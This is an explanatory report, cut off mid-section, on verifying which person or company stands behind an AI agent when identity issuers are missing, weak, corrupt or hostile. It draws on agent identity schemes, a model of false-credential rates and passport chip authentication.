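# Verifying who stands behind an AI agent when identity issuers are unreliable or hostile

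## How an AI agent is tied to a person or company

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as ordering goods, booking travel or making phone calls, without a human instruction at every step. The law does not treat agents as persons, so an agent cannot appear in court or owe damages. Anyone who suffers a loss through one has to find its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acted. Most proposals for making agents accountable tie each agent to a principal whose legal identity has been checked by an authority, such as a passport office, a company register, or a bank that relies on both. The tie is only as reliable as that authority, which in many countries is missing, careless, corrupt or hostile to the people it registers.

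Suppose a trader imports irrigation pumps into a country with an unreliable company register, and uses an agent to find suppliers, compare quotations and place orders. The agent orders forty pumps from a manufacturer abroad on thirty days' credit. The manufacturer has never dealt with the trader and sees only the agent's messages. If it ships the pumps and isn't paid, it needs to know whom it can pursue.

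### The chain from an action to an official record

To answer that question, the manufacturer needs four links. The order must lead to a particular agent, the agent to a cryptographic key, the key to a principal, and the principal to an entry in an official record, such as a company registration, that a court or debt collector can act on.

For the first link, the manufacturer needs to identify one particular copy of an AI model working for one user, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls an "agent instance". The model's name doesn't identify the instance, because thousands of people may run copies of the same model, each with different instructions, tools and memory.

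A digital signature does this by way of a key. The agent's software holds two mathematically related numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can hand to anyone. To sign the order, the software computes

*s* = Sign(private key, order)

and sends *s* along with the order. The manufacturer then computes Verify(public key, order, *s*). In practice the result is "true" only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that text. If someone on the way changes forty pumps to four hundred, the check fails.

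A valid signature shows which key approved the order, but not whose key it is, and a thief who copies the private key can produce equally valid signatures. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people sharing their passwords with agents or giving agents long-lived access codes that work for anyone who holds them. A supplier's records would then show the trader logging in even if it was the agent or a stranger. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

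That binding, the third link, is a credential, a statement signed by an issuer, which is an authority that checks an identity and vouches for it. It might read, "The holder of this public key is Company X, until 30 June." The manufacturer is the relying party, which must decide whether to accept the statement. It verifies the issuer's signature with the issuer's public key, just as it verified the signature on the order. This shows only that the issuer vouched for the company. Whether the statement is true depends on what the issuer did before signing it, which the manufacturer cannot determine by calculation.

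A key may leak, an employee may leave, or a company may dissolve before a credential expires. The issuer can then revoke the credential (cancel it early), but this protects only relying parties that check its current status. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from GLEIF, the foundation that runs a global numbering system for companies, considers a chain of four credentials. A computer can check the chain in about a millisecond if it has recent copies of the keys and revocation data, but needs several seconds if it must fetch everything afresh. The paper assumes 28 million transactions a day, roughly the American volume of low-risk consumer purchases such as rides and groceries. At that volume, checking against stored copies would take less than one server, while fetching the data each time would take thousands. Large relying parties will therefore use stored copies, and will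 keep accepting a revoked credential until they refresh those copies.

### Identity binding

Chan and colleagues call the third and fourth links together "identity binding", which they define as authenticating an identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. The steps can fail separately. A bank may check the trader's passport carefully but then let any software with the right password act on the account. Or a sound cryptographic link may lead to a company whose papers nobody examined.

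An agent can be linked to an identity without making that identity public. Chan and colleagues compare this to number plates, which link a car to a driver through a registry. Access to the identity might be limited to authorised parties, for instance when someone brings a legal claim, or the credential might show only that a real person is responsible. They also suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when needed, much as internet providers hand over subscriber details in a criminal investigation. Identity information attached to an agent's output as metadata is easy to remove, and a public link exposes people to harassment, discourages whistleblowing and gives data thieves a target. Chan and colleagues conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

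A sealed name would be enough for the pump order. The manufacturer only needs confidence that the name exists and is the right one, and that it can get the name if the invoice goes unpaid. But secrecy makes the issuer's work harder to check, because the manufacturer cannot compare a name it hasn't seen with anything else it knows.

The principal is not always solely responsible. Chan and colleagues mention managers who review an agent's actions, and the company that employs those managers. According to GLEIF, Thomas Hardjono of MIT counts five parties in a typical agent payment: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud provider that hosts the agent, the start-up that offers the payment service, and the bank that holds the account. When software initiates the payment, their obligations to one another are unclear by default. Identity binding establishes who the parties are, but a court or a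 contract must still divide the liability among them.

### Permission and behaviour are separate questions

Knowing whose agent it is does not establish its authorisation, meaning what its principal has allowed it to do. The manufacturer may know for certain that the agent belongs to the trader and still not have a valid order, because the trader may have told the agent to buy at most ten pumps, or to buy only from suppliers on a list.

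At a workshop that informed GLEIF's paper, Marija Vlajković of the World Bank distinguished the fairly stable part of an authorisation from the part that changes. An officer's power to act for a company, or an agent's power to act for the officer, is stable enough to write into a credential. Whether a particular payment may go ahead depends on sanctions lists, the other party's status and the remaining budget, which can all change between two orders. Someone has to check these at the time of the transaction. GLEIF lists five candidates, including the buyer's bank and the buyer itself, but doesn't choose among them.

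A third matter is how the agent behaves. Chan and colleagues use the word certification for assurances about an agent's operation or properties, such as which tools it can reach, how much autonomy it has, or whether it deletes confidential data after use. Verifying an agent's owner does not establish any of this, and a well-built agent may still belong to a swindler. TRACE, a specification that the Linux Foundation (2026) took in from the security company OPAQUE in August, falls under certification because it uses hardware to produce evidence of what software an agent is running, not of who answers for it.

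Certification also depends on issuers, and some have been unreliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites but often did none of the checks it advertised. One study they cite found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal.

### The main schemes in late 2026

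Several groups are building the chain from different starting records, and some start with internet domain names. Agent Name Service (ANS), which became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026 with eleven supporting organisations, links each agent to a domain name that its operator owns. The trader might register an agent as `ans://v1.0.0.orders.trader.example`, where `v1.0.0` is the agent's version. According to *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* (Rudra, 2026), the operator proves control of the domain, the agent then receives certificates, and the registration goes into a public log. When the order arrives, the manufacturer can check that the registration exists, that nobody has revoked it, and that the agent holds the matching key.

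Agent Name Service (ANS) lets applications decide what an agent may do, according to the project's site, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. ANS also does not establish who owns the domain, since proving control over a domain shows only that someone can edit its settings. Domain companies have an interest in this approach. People from GoDaddy, which sells domain names, hold three of the five seats on the first steering committee, although Rudra notes that after an election within twelve months no company may hold half the seats or more. In April, Identity Digital (2026), which operates a large portfolio of domain endings, launched a rival identifier called DNSid. The company promises to bind every agent to "verifiable ownership", which also relies on domain names.

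The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) starts by identifying the company, using the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a unique code for a legal entity. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) states that the LEI is part of regulatory reporting in more than 100 jurisdictions. Kech is the foundation's chief executive and so has an interest in promoting the LEI. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) turns the code into a digital credential, and further credentials can name the people who hold a role in the company.

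GLEIF proposes an additional credential for agents, the Agent Mandate Credential. Its working paper gives the example of a finance director who authorises an agent to make currency transfers up to a fixed amount for a fixed period. The director, who already holds a credential for that office, issues the mandate to the agent's cryptographic identifier. The mandate specifies the class of actions, any transaction limits, the permitted counterparties and the dates of validity. The agent's identifier is created as a delegated identifier in the director's key log, so the two are linked from the start. To make a payment, the agent presents the whole chain of credentials, from company to officer to mandate. The payment provider verifies each signature and checks that the mandate is still in force and covers the transaction before paying. Each action leaves a signed record that can be used in any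 later dispute.

This comes closest to what the pump manufacturer needs, because it links identity to permission. GLEIF has also sketched a pilot on cross-border supplier payments that resembles the trader's case. But nobody has defined the mandate's exact format, and payment providers have no standard interface for checking one. Nor has anyone settled whether an agent that hands work to a second agent may pass on its authority, or whether the second agent needs its own mandate. Kech's one example of a vLEI tied to a working agent was a prototype, a hackathon entry that let customers verify a company's voice or chat agent during a call.

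GLEIF prefers that the organisation using an agent issue the agent's credentials itself, so that the chain of credentials leads to an identifiable organisation instead of an account on some platform. The organisation would then vouch for its own agent, and the only outside check in the chain would be the one on the organisation.

A looser family of schemes uses decentralised identifiers, which a holder can create without applying to a central registry. Each identifier leads to a document listing the holder's public keys. A verifiable credential is a signed, machine-readable statement that an issuer makes about the holder. The Decentralized Identity Foundation is developing a framework of this kind for agents, which the identity-checking company Vouched donated in March 2026. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* announced the framework's new name, KYA-OS,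 short for Know Your Agent Operating System. A self-made identifier can show that today's customer is the same as last month's, which is useful to a supplier. But it carries no legal name until an issuer adds one, and anyone can be an issuer, including a government ministry or a relative of the trader.

Card networks have gone furthest in tying agents to people or companies in practice. GLEIF reports that Visa and Mastercard have both been processing live payments initiated by agents since December 2025. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's consent in "mandates", which cover either a single purchase or purchases that follow preset rules. The bank behind a card has carried out "know your customer" (KYC) checks, the identity checks that the law requires of banks and some other firms. The merchant doesn't need the buyer's name because the bank has it, so card payments are a working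 example of how an agent can be linked to a person or company without making the link public.

This convenience disappears when no bank handles the payment. Software can also pay in digital currency through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments. Base reported about 3.1 million such payments on its blockchain in the thirty days to 29 May 2026, averaging 39 cents each. GLEIF observes that the checks a regulated intermediary would have made must then travel with the payment or happen when it is executed; otherwise nobody makes them.

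China has a national identity layer that uses police records to back the identities of individuals and company records to back those of firms. It splits knowledge of a person's identity between separate bodies, which affects how much danger an issuer can pose to the people it identifies.

### Drafts, and no ratified standard

Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) found that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by the middle of the year, and more drafts have appeared since. The Linux Foundation calls the ANS specification "formalized", but the project's own site describes the published documents as drafts under active development. The project's proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, have no formal standing there. Some of the parts are mature. The LEI is an international standard, and the World Wide Web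 Consortium has approved formats for decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials. However, these standards cover companies and credentials in general, and none specifies how to tie an agent to its principal.

In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is responsible for this work. Its February 2026 draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked industry basic questions, such as how a business might identify its agents and what information an agent's identity should include. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Responding to a separate NIST request for information on securing AI agent systems, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, warned that people expect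 detailed results from an identity layer that "is still maturing in its use and deployment". In mid-November, the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments on a "potential" project. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the page now uses in place of AI.) Federal agencies themselves have no unified system for establishing the identity of agents, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

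The NIST project is mainly about a business keeping track of its own software. *Shaping the future of AI security*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out that the project is not aimed at external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may be. The pump manufacturer, by contrast, has to deal with a stranger's agent. NIST's August post acknowledges that the consumer-facing version of this problem is harder, because a business has little or no control over the agent's identity and may struggle to tell an agent from a human.

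The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is working through a focus group, which can prepare material for the agency's standard-setting committees but cannot adopt standards itself.

### Where each chain ends

The schemes use different cryptography and give a relying party different information, but each one relies on a statement from a record that someone else keeps.

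| Scheme | What a successful check shows | Outside record behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service, DNSid | The agent belongs to whoever controls a certain domain | Domain name registrations |
| Verifiable LEI with Agent Mandate Credential (proposed) | A named officer of a certain company gave the agent this authority | National company registers |
| Decentralised identifiers with verifiable credentials | A certain issuer made a certain statement about the holder | Whatever the issuer consulted, if anything |
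| Card and payment networks | A bank's customer approved the payment | The bank's KYC file, drawn from identity documents and company papers |
| China's national layer | The authorities can identify the principal | Police records and company records |

GLEIF argues that standards should bind agents to existing organisational identities instead of inventing new ones. This is sensible, since a new global register of agents would still need a source for its names. GLEIF also says its credentials let outsiders verify how a company, its officers and its agents are connected without relying on a third party to attest to those relationships. That is right about the relationships, but confirming that the company exists still depends on each country's local registries, which are at the base of GLEIF's own diagram of the system. An organisation that issues LEIs compares an application with the registry's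 entry but cannot repeat the registry's work.

Going one step further back does not help much, because each record relies on an earlier one. The register accepted a filing, perhaps with a copy of a director's passport. The passport office relied on an earlier document, often a birth certificate issued on the word of whoever reported the birth. A bank that opens an account for the trader's company starts from one of these records and trusts everything before it. The credential looks the same whether or not an official along the way checked the facts.

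In the pump order, the trader's agent may present a mandate, an officer's credential and a company credential, all with valid signatures. If the register accepted a false filing, the manufacturer can prove which company owes it money, but nobody stands behind that company. An honest trader can also lose the order if the register has left its application unprocessed for a year. An LEI issuer then has no entry to confirm, so the agent has no company credential to show, and a careful manufacturer turns the order down.

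## Four ways an issuing authority can fail

The trader's company register could fail in ways other than a false filing or a year's delay. Officials might sell entries, the government might use the register to deceive foreigners, or the trader's region might have no working register. These cases look alike from abroad but need different remedies. Better training for clerks, for example, reduces careless errors but doesn't stop a ministry from issuing false papers on purpose.

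### The four conditions

An issuer is missing when nobody has both the standing and the reach to give the applicant a credential. An issuer has standing if relying parties would accept its word, and reach if the applicant can get to it, afford its fees and meet its requirements. A village chief may know everyone in the district but have no standing with a foreign manufacturer, while a ministry whose only office is in a distant capital has standing but little reach.

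A weak issuer makes errors that nobody inside it intends. A clerk mistypes a name, loses a file or accepts a forged birth certificate. The applicant may be lying, but the clerk doesn't know it.

At a corrupt issuer, officials knowingly break the institution's rules for private gain. They sell credentials to people who have no right to them, or withhold credentials until applicants pay a bribe.

A hostile issuer is an institution that knowingly uses its power to vouch, refuse or trace against relying parties or the people it identifies. When one of its officials signs a false credential, that official is following orders. A state that gives its spies genuine passports in invented names is a hostile issuer to foreign border officers, however well it serves its ordinary citizens.

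A South African case illustrates the difference between a corrupt issuer and a hostile one. Business Report (2026) describes a scheme in which foreigners allegedly colluded with officials to enter Department of Home Affairs offices. They used the fingerprints of unsuspecting South Africans with their own photographs to obtain South African passports. One official built a mansion on a salary of 25,000 rand a month. The acting head of the Special Investigating Unit (2026), which investigates wrongdoing in state bodies, said that permits and visas "were sold to the highest bidder". The issuer was corrupt rather than hostile because the state was acting against the sellers. The president had authorised the investigation, and the unit published its findings. The issuer would have been hostile if the leadership had known of the trade and protected it.

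An honest issuer can also have its signing keys stolen, as happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites. Under the definitions above, such an issuer is weak, because it failed to protect its keys but nobody inside meant any harm. The damage can still be as bad as what a hostile issuer does. A careless clerk can only approve people who apply, but a thief with the key can sign a credential for any name without an application, and the issuer's files will not show it. Relying parties therefore have to treat everything signed with that key as suspect until the issuer replaces it. The thief cannot turn honest applicants away, and cannot look up who is behind an agent without also stealing the issuer's records. If an employee sold the key, the issuer was corrupt. If the management discovers the theft and hides it, the issuer becomes hostile, because it knowingly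 lets relying parties trust false credentials.

### Three kinds of harm

Each condition can lead to three harms. In a false attestation, an issuer vouches for an identity that is untrue or belongs to someone else. The relying party usually bears the loss, though the South Africans whose fingerprints went into other people's passports were victims too. In a wrongful refusal, an issuer denies, delays or withdraws a credential the applicant is entitled to. In a misuse of tracing, someone follows the link from an agent to its principal's legal identity for a purpose, such as blackmail or reprisal, that the principal did not accept and that no fair legal process supports.

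The table gives an invented case for each combination. A missing issuer cannot vouch or trace, so the first row shows what happens when someone else does so instead.

| Condition | False attestation | Wrongful refusal | Misuse of tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | With no register to consult, an online marketplace vouches for whatever company name a user types, and a swindler's agent trades under a rival's name | A trader has no official record, so suppliers reject the trader's agent | A phone company's customer list is the only way to find an agent's owner, and no law limits who may search it |
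| Weak | A clerk accepts a forged director's passport, and the new company's agent orders pumps it will never pay for | A misspelt name in the register makes a bank's software reject a valid agent | An office leaves its file of agents and owners unprotected, and thieves pick out the rich ones |
| Corrupt | An official sells a citizen's identity to a stranger, whose agent borrows money in the citizen's name | A clerk holds back a company certificate until the owner pays, and the owner's agent misses the planting season | An official tells a competitor who is behind an anonymous purchasing agent |
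| Hostile | A ministry registers a front company for its spies, whose agent questions foreign engineers about their work | A government cancels the identity papers of its critics, and their agents can no longer make payments | A government orders an issuer to name the person whose agent sent documents to a newspaper |

### People with no official record

The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates from 2024 data that more than 800 million people, or one in ten, have no official proof of identity. That is down from 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. More than half of the 800 million are children whose births nobody registered, which leaves perhaps 400 million others. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 80% of adults have an official ID, but in nine countries fewer than 70% do.

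UNICEF's *The Right Start in Life* (2024) estimates that 150 million children under five have no birth registration. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 90 million of them, and only 51% of young children there are registered. A further 55 million children worldwide are reportedly registered but have no birth certificate to prove it. These figures cannot be added to the World Bank's, because the World Bank uses UNICEF's registration rates for its own count of children. The true number of unregistered children may be somewhat larger, because much of the data comes from household surveys, and UNICEF warns that parents may think they have registered a birth when they have only told a church or a village chief.

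Most of these people live in countries that have a registry, so the usual problem is that the registry doesn't reach them. A mother of seven in Tanzania told UNICEF that her eldest child got a birth certificate only when college required one, and then only with a friend's help. In the 51 countries with data, 53% of those caring for unregistered children did not know how to register a birth. According to the 2021 edition of the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, 46% of adults without an ID in low-income countries blamed the documents they would have to produce, 44% the distance and 40% the cost.

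The documents matter because a gap in one register can lead to a refusal at the next. At least 90 of the 175 countries in that dataset require every applicant for a national ID to show a birth certificate, although at least 60 offer another route to people who lack the usual papers. Even an honest ID office may therefore turn away an adult whose birth was never recorded. The World Bank reports that about 41% of adults without an ID say they cannot buy a SIM card. Without one, they have no mobile money account for an agent to pay from.

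A paper card is also of limited use to software, which can link an agent to its principal automatically only if the principal can prove their identity online. In *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*, Eichholtzer (2026) counts 89 countries with a system for proving identity online and more than 2.8 billion people without access to one, of whom 1.8 billion are adults. The gap by this measure is several times the number of adults with no ID at all.

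### Agents with no issuer

An agent can lack an issuer even when its principal has valid identity documents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call this failure "no issuing authority" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 report for the Australian government. They distinguish three settings. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can issue their identities itself. When several organisations share a platform, they can agree on a common identity system as a condition of joining. On the open internet, nobody can impose such a system.

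Reid and colleagues give two reasons. The first is standing, since there may be no party entitled to issue identities to everyone's agents. The second is reach, since the agents may be too numerous and spread over too many jurisdictions for any one issuer to cover. Without identities, no one can link records of past actions to the agents that took them, so an agent that cheats one supplier can approach the next under a new name.

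Self-hosted agents, which people run on their own computers or on rented servers, are the hardest to cover. They often use free software such as OpenClaw, which appeared in January 2026. A company that runs agents for its customers already has accounts for those customers and can issue credentials to the agents as part of the service, but a self-hosted agent has no such company behind it. A commercial platform could offer to identify the agent, but Reid and colleagues point out that a platform has no incentive to vouch for agents it doesn't control, and nobody can compel the owner to apply.

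They also cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for agents. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents for each known person. The count doesn't show how many other people the researchers missed.

The usual model for a solution is Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that gives websites the certificates they need for encrypted connections. Reid and colleagues say no such issuer exists for agents and that nobody has the authority or funding to build one. They suggest a government-funded standards body. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a similar service for people who run their own agents, because these people might otherwise lose access to services that demand an ID.

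Let's Encrypt is a good model for issuing IDs widely, but not for establishing who is legally responsible for an agent. It can be free and automatic because it checks only that the applicant controls a domain name, which a computer can test in seconds. As with Agent Name Service, a supplier could recognise an agent it had dealt with before but would not know whom to sue. Chan and colleagues list four conditions for relying on an agent's ID, but they leave aside the fourth, which is that the relying party trusts whoever created the ID.

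### Bribes for genuine documents

Corruption is widespread where people have measured it. Afrobarometer's *Inadequate access and corruption mark public service delivery for many Africans* reports on surveys in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025. Among people who had sought an identity document in the previous year, 29% said they had to pay a bribe to get it. In Congo-Brazzaville, 64% said so. Bribes for identity documents had become more common over the decade in the 30 countries with earlier data. Poor people and young people were more likely to pay bribes for public services.

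Many of the 29% who paid were presumably entitled to the document and paid to get past an obstructive official. For them the harm was a threatened wrongful refusal, and the credential they received was accurate. The survey doesn't separate them from people who paid for an identity that wasn't theirs, so the 29% isn't a rate of false documents. Still, an official who takes bribes to issue accurate documents may also take them to issue false ones, so a relying party has reason to worry about a register where bribes are routine.

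### How many of an issuer's credentials are false

A relying party rarely learns how strict an issuer is, but it can work out what strictness would mean. Suppose a share *s* of applicants seek a false identity, a share *f* of those impostors succeed, and the issuer refuses a share *b* of honest applicants. Out of all applicants, *sf* then receive a false credential and (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*) receive a true one. The share of the issuer's credentials that are false is therefore

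false share = *sf* / [*sf* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)]

In a hypothetical example, a careful office has 100,000 applicants, of whom 1% are impostors. It mistakenly accepts 5% of the impostors and refuses 2% of the honest applicants. It therefore issues 50 false credentials and 97,020 true ones, so about 0.05% are false. A lax office also has 100,000 applicants, but 10% are impostors and it accepts 90% of them. If it also refuses 2% of the honest applicants, it issues 9,000 false credentials and 88,200 true ones, so about 9% are false.

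The lax office does worse for two reasons, and the table separates them.

| Office | Impostors among applicants (*s*) | Impostors who succeed (*f*) | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Poor checks, few impostors | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Good checks, many impostors | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Poor checks, many impostors | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Either change alone keeps the false share below 1%. Together they raise it about 180-fold, because the effects multiply.

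Real figures for *s* and *f* are scarce, but Britain once published some. According to Dawn's *UK issued 10,000 bogus passports* (2007), the Home Office minister Joan Ryan told parliament that the passport service had received 16,500 fraudulent applications in the year to September 2006 and had approved about 10,000 of them. It issued 6.6 million passports a year. Ryan cautioned that precise figures were hard to obtain, but taken at face value, these imply that *s* was about 0.25% and *f* about 61%. The service missed most of the fraud, but only 0.15% of its passports were false because so few applications were fraudulent. If one application in ten had been fraudulent, about 6% of the passports issued under the same checks would have been false.

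Wrongful refusals also raise the false share. If the lax office refused half of its honest applicants instead of 2%, the false share would rise from 9% to about 17%, since impostors would make up more of those who got through. So an office can't make its credentials more reliable simply by being difficult. Bribery may also raise the false share, if honest people give up and impostors are willing to pay. *b* covers only people who apply, so the formula leaves out the parents who never learned how to register a birth.

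### Why impostors gather at lax issuers

An issuer's *s* depends on its own checks as well as on the population it serves, because impostors choose where to apply. If relying parties accept two issuers' credentials on equal terms, a false credential from either is equally useful, so an impostor does best to apply where the checks are weakest or the bribe is lowest. Most honest applicants have to use the office where they were born or where they live. A lax issuer therefore attracts more impostors without a matching increase in honest applicants, and its *s* rises.

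Even a small difference in strictness between offices can increase the number of false credentials if impostors move to the laxer one. Imagine two offices, each with 99,000 honest applicants and 1,000 impostors. Both refuse 2% of honest applicants, but the stricter office accepts 5% of impostors and the laxer one accepts 10%, so they issue 50 and 100 false credentials respectively. Now suppose 900 impostors move from the stricter office to the laxer one, and neither office changes its checks. The stricter office now issues only 5 false credentials, so its record improves tenfold. The laxer office issues 190, which raises the total from 150 to 195.

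This argument rests on incentives, and the British figures cannot be used to test it because they cover a single issuer. How readily impostors move between issuers will also depend on the credential. A passport applicant needs some plausible claim to citizenship, or an official willing to supply one. A company can often register in a country where it does no business, and an agent's owner can apply online from anywhere, so impostors are likely to find it easier to move when seeking the credentials that agents will use. An issuer's past record may therefore be a poor guide to its future reliability. A small register may have had few false entries only because its credentials were not yet worth faking, and that changes once large relying parties start accepting them.

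### Two hard cases

In the first case, an honest office operates under a hostile government. Its clerks check every application properly and take no bribes, but the government can order them to hand over the name behind any agent. The World Bank knew of only six countries where the body that runs the national ID system was completely independent. In at least 93 countries, it was part of an interior or home affairs ministry. Chan and colleagues warn that overreaching governments could also force companies that run AI systems to reveal their users.

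The definition of hostility requires that someone knowingly use the power, so an office is not hostile merely because it is part of a ministry. But the issuer has to include whoever can command the office. Otherwise, an issuer with honest clerks could seem harmless whatever the institution did. Once the government starts using the files against its critics, the issuer is hostile in tracing, even if everything it attests is still true. A foreign manufacturer can reasonably accept its credential for a pump company, but a journalist in the issuer's country would be unwise to register an agent there.

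The second hard case is an issuer that is reliable for most citizens but hostile to one minority. UNICEF's *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still ‘invisible’* (2024) lists discrimination by gender, ethnicity or religion among the barriers to birth registration in some places. In some countries, single mothers or mothers without a marriage certificate may not be allowed to register a child. Entitlement needs a standard from outside the issuer, such as the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which gives every child the right to be registered immediately after birth. If the issuer's own law were the standard, an official could say that refusing these mothers is not wrongful because they have no entitlement, and a hostile state could make any refusal legitimate by changing its rules.

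Such an issuer is hostile to the minority but may be sound for everyone else, so a single grade or an average for the whole institution would mislead. A *b* of 2% could mean that the office makes occasional mistakes with applicants of all kinds, or that it refuses every member of a group that makes up 2% of honest applicants. The formula gives the same false share in both cases. The credentials the office does issue may be as accurate as any, so a relying party that looks only at the credentials it receives will see nothing wrong. But if it treats a missing credential as a sign of dishonesty, it turns away the people the issuer has already excluded.

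## What a genuine passport proves and what it does not

Like the pump manufacturer, border officers must decide every day whether to accept a stranger's credential without seeing how the foreign authority that issued it works. Countries had long experience with this problem in passports before agent credentials began to raise it. Many passports now carry a chip with a digital signature. According to the Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report*, 145 countries were issuing such passports by 2020, and about a billion were in circulation.

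### How a border system checks the chip

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, sets the technical standard for passports. Each issuing state's country signing authority uses a master private key to certify document signers, the systems that sign individual passports with their own keys.

When the passport office makes a passport, it writes the holder's details to the chip in separate blocks, one for the text on the printed page, another for the photograph, and so on. For each block it computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the block. The document signer then signs the list of hashes:

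*s* = Sign(signer's private key, list of hashes)

The signer's own certificate contains its public key and a signature from the level above:

*c* = Sign(master private key, signer's public key)

At the border, the inspection system works back up the chain.

1. It finds the master public key of the state named in the passport. The border authority must have obtained this key beforehand, because a forger could put any key on a chip.
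2. It uses the master public key to verify *c*, and checks that the state has not revoked the signer's certificate.
3. It uses the signer's public key to verify *s*.
4. It recomputes the hashes from the data on the chip and compares them with the signed list.

This procedure is called passive authentication because the chip only supplies data. If a forger swaps the photograph, its hash changes and step 4 fails. If the forger also replaces the stored hash, the signature check in step 3 fails. Signing the new list with the forger's own key would require a certificate for that key, which only the holder of the state's master private key can make.

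ICAO explains that after a successful check, the border authority knows that a genuine authority issued the passport and that nobody has altered the details since. The details could still have been wrong when the issuing office entered them.

Even this depends on the state keeping its private keys secret. Stolen keys remain a problem, as ICAO's Christopher Hornek acknowledges in *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)* (2026), although theft is a failure to protect the keys rather than a flaw in the mathematics behind the signatures. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would be able to work out private keys from public certificates, so its owner could sign passports for any state that still used today's methods. Passports can be valid for ten years, so states have to prepare well before such a machine exists. At a November 2025 meeting of ICAO's advisory group on traveller identification,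 states agreed to issue passports with quantum-safe signatures by 2035 at the latest.

### Copied chips

A criminal can also copy a genuine chip. The copy contains the same data and signature, so it passes passive authentication.

To catch copies, some states give each chip its own private key, which never leaves the chip, and include the matching public key in the signed data. In a check called active authentication, the border system sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the system verifies the signature. A copy fails this check because it lacks the private key. A newer method, chip authentication, serves the same purpose. A copied chip still contains the original holder's photograph, so it is most useful to a lookalike.

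Both checks are optional for the issuing state, and some states have set them up badly. According to ICAO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Traveller Identification Programme (TAG/TRIP) Fifth Meeting Report* (2025), several states put chip authentication in their passports but left out information that inspection systems need to run it. The group approved a workaround for borders because travellers already had the faulty passports.

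ICAO recommends showing the officer one of at least three results: success, no response from a chip, or failure. No response may mean that the passport never had a chip, that the chip has an electrical fault, or that someone destroyed it to avoid the check. Each state decides what the officer does next.

### No single root

Hornek describes the arrangement as a "sovereign" framework with "no single root". Each state's master key is the top of its own chain, and no world authority can certify or cancel it. If one country interviews every applicant and another sells passports illicitly, passports from both will pass the check at a border system that holds both countries' keys.

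States can exchange master keys directly, through diplomats, or through ICAO's Public Key Directory (PKD), which opened in 2007. ICAO also publishes a master list of the keys states have deposited with it. In 2025 ICAO held 24 ceremonies to import keys, and in 13 of them a representative brought the key to Montreal in person, according to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026). These precautions show that a key came from a certain state, but not how carefully that state's clerks examine birth certificates.

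By the end of 2025 the list held 536 certificates from 95 issuers, an average of more than five each. A state signs with a master key for up to five years, according to Secure Identity Alliance's *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management*, so border authorities need its older keys to check passports that are still valid. At least 50 of the countries that were issuing chip passports in 2020 were not on the list, though some may share their keys in other ways.

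A new version of the directory went live on 27 March 2026, replacing a ten-year-old system. It handles more kinds of document, including digital visas and electronic identity cards. ICAO also planned to open a paid programme for private companies in September, after a pilot with fifty of them. Airlines could then check a passport remotely through the traveller's phone, and a company that runs AI agents might check its customers the same way.

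### How many borders check

At the launch, 101 of ICAO's 193 member states participated in the directory, or just over half. ICAO announced the figure as "107 of ICAO's 193 Member States", but its own list of the 107 participants includes six that are not member states: the United Nations, the European Union, the Southern African Development Community, Hong Kong, Macao and Bermuda. ICAO (2026) counted 110 participants in June but did not name the new ones.

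These numbers do not measure how many borders check chips. A member may upload its own keys and never use anyone else's, while a non-member can download the data for free or get keys directly from other states. ICAO does not appear to measure actual use. At the November 2025 meeting, the chair of one of its working groups was still suggesting that the directory's success could be judged by whether borders use the certificates.

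Indirect evidence suggests that checking is far from universal. One aim of the same meeting was to increase chip validation at borders, and using the directory is only a recommended practice for states. ICAO (2026) finds that newer participants tend to have "quite limited experience" of issuing and verifying electronic documents. In July 2025, Argentina and 16 other Latin American and Caribbean states submitted a paper to ICAO's assembly, *Propuesta de oportunidades de mejora en la implementación*. It reports that some countries do not regularly download certificates and revocation lists. Those countries may accept passports from a signer whose certificate the issuing state has already revoked.

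A state has to distribute the keys to the inspection system at every airport, port and road crossing, keep them current, and train officers to deal with failures. This work is probably a bigger obstacle than the membership fee, which is about $18,400 in 2026.

### Four claims in one document

A traveller who presents a passport makes four claims at once:

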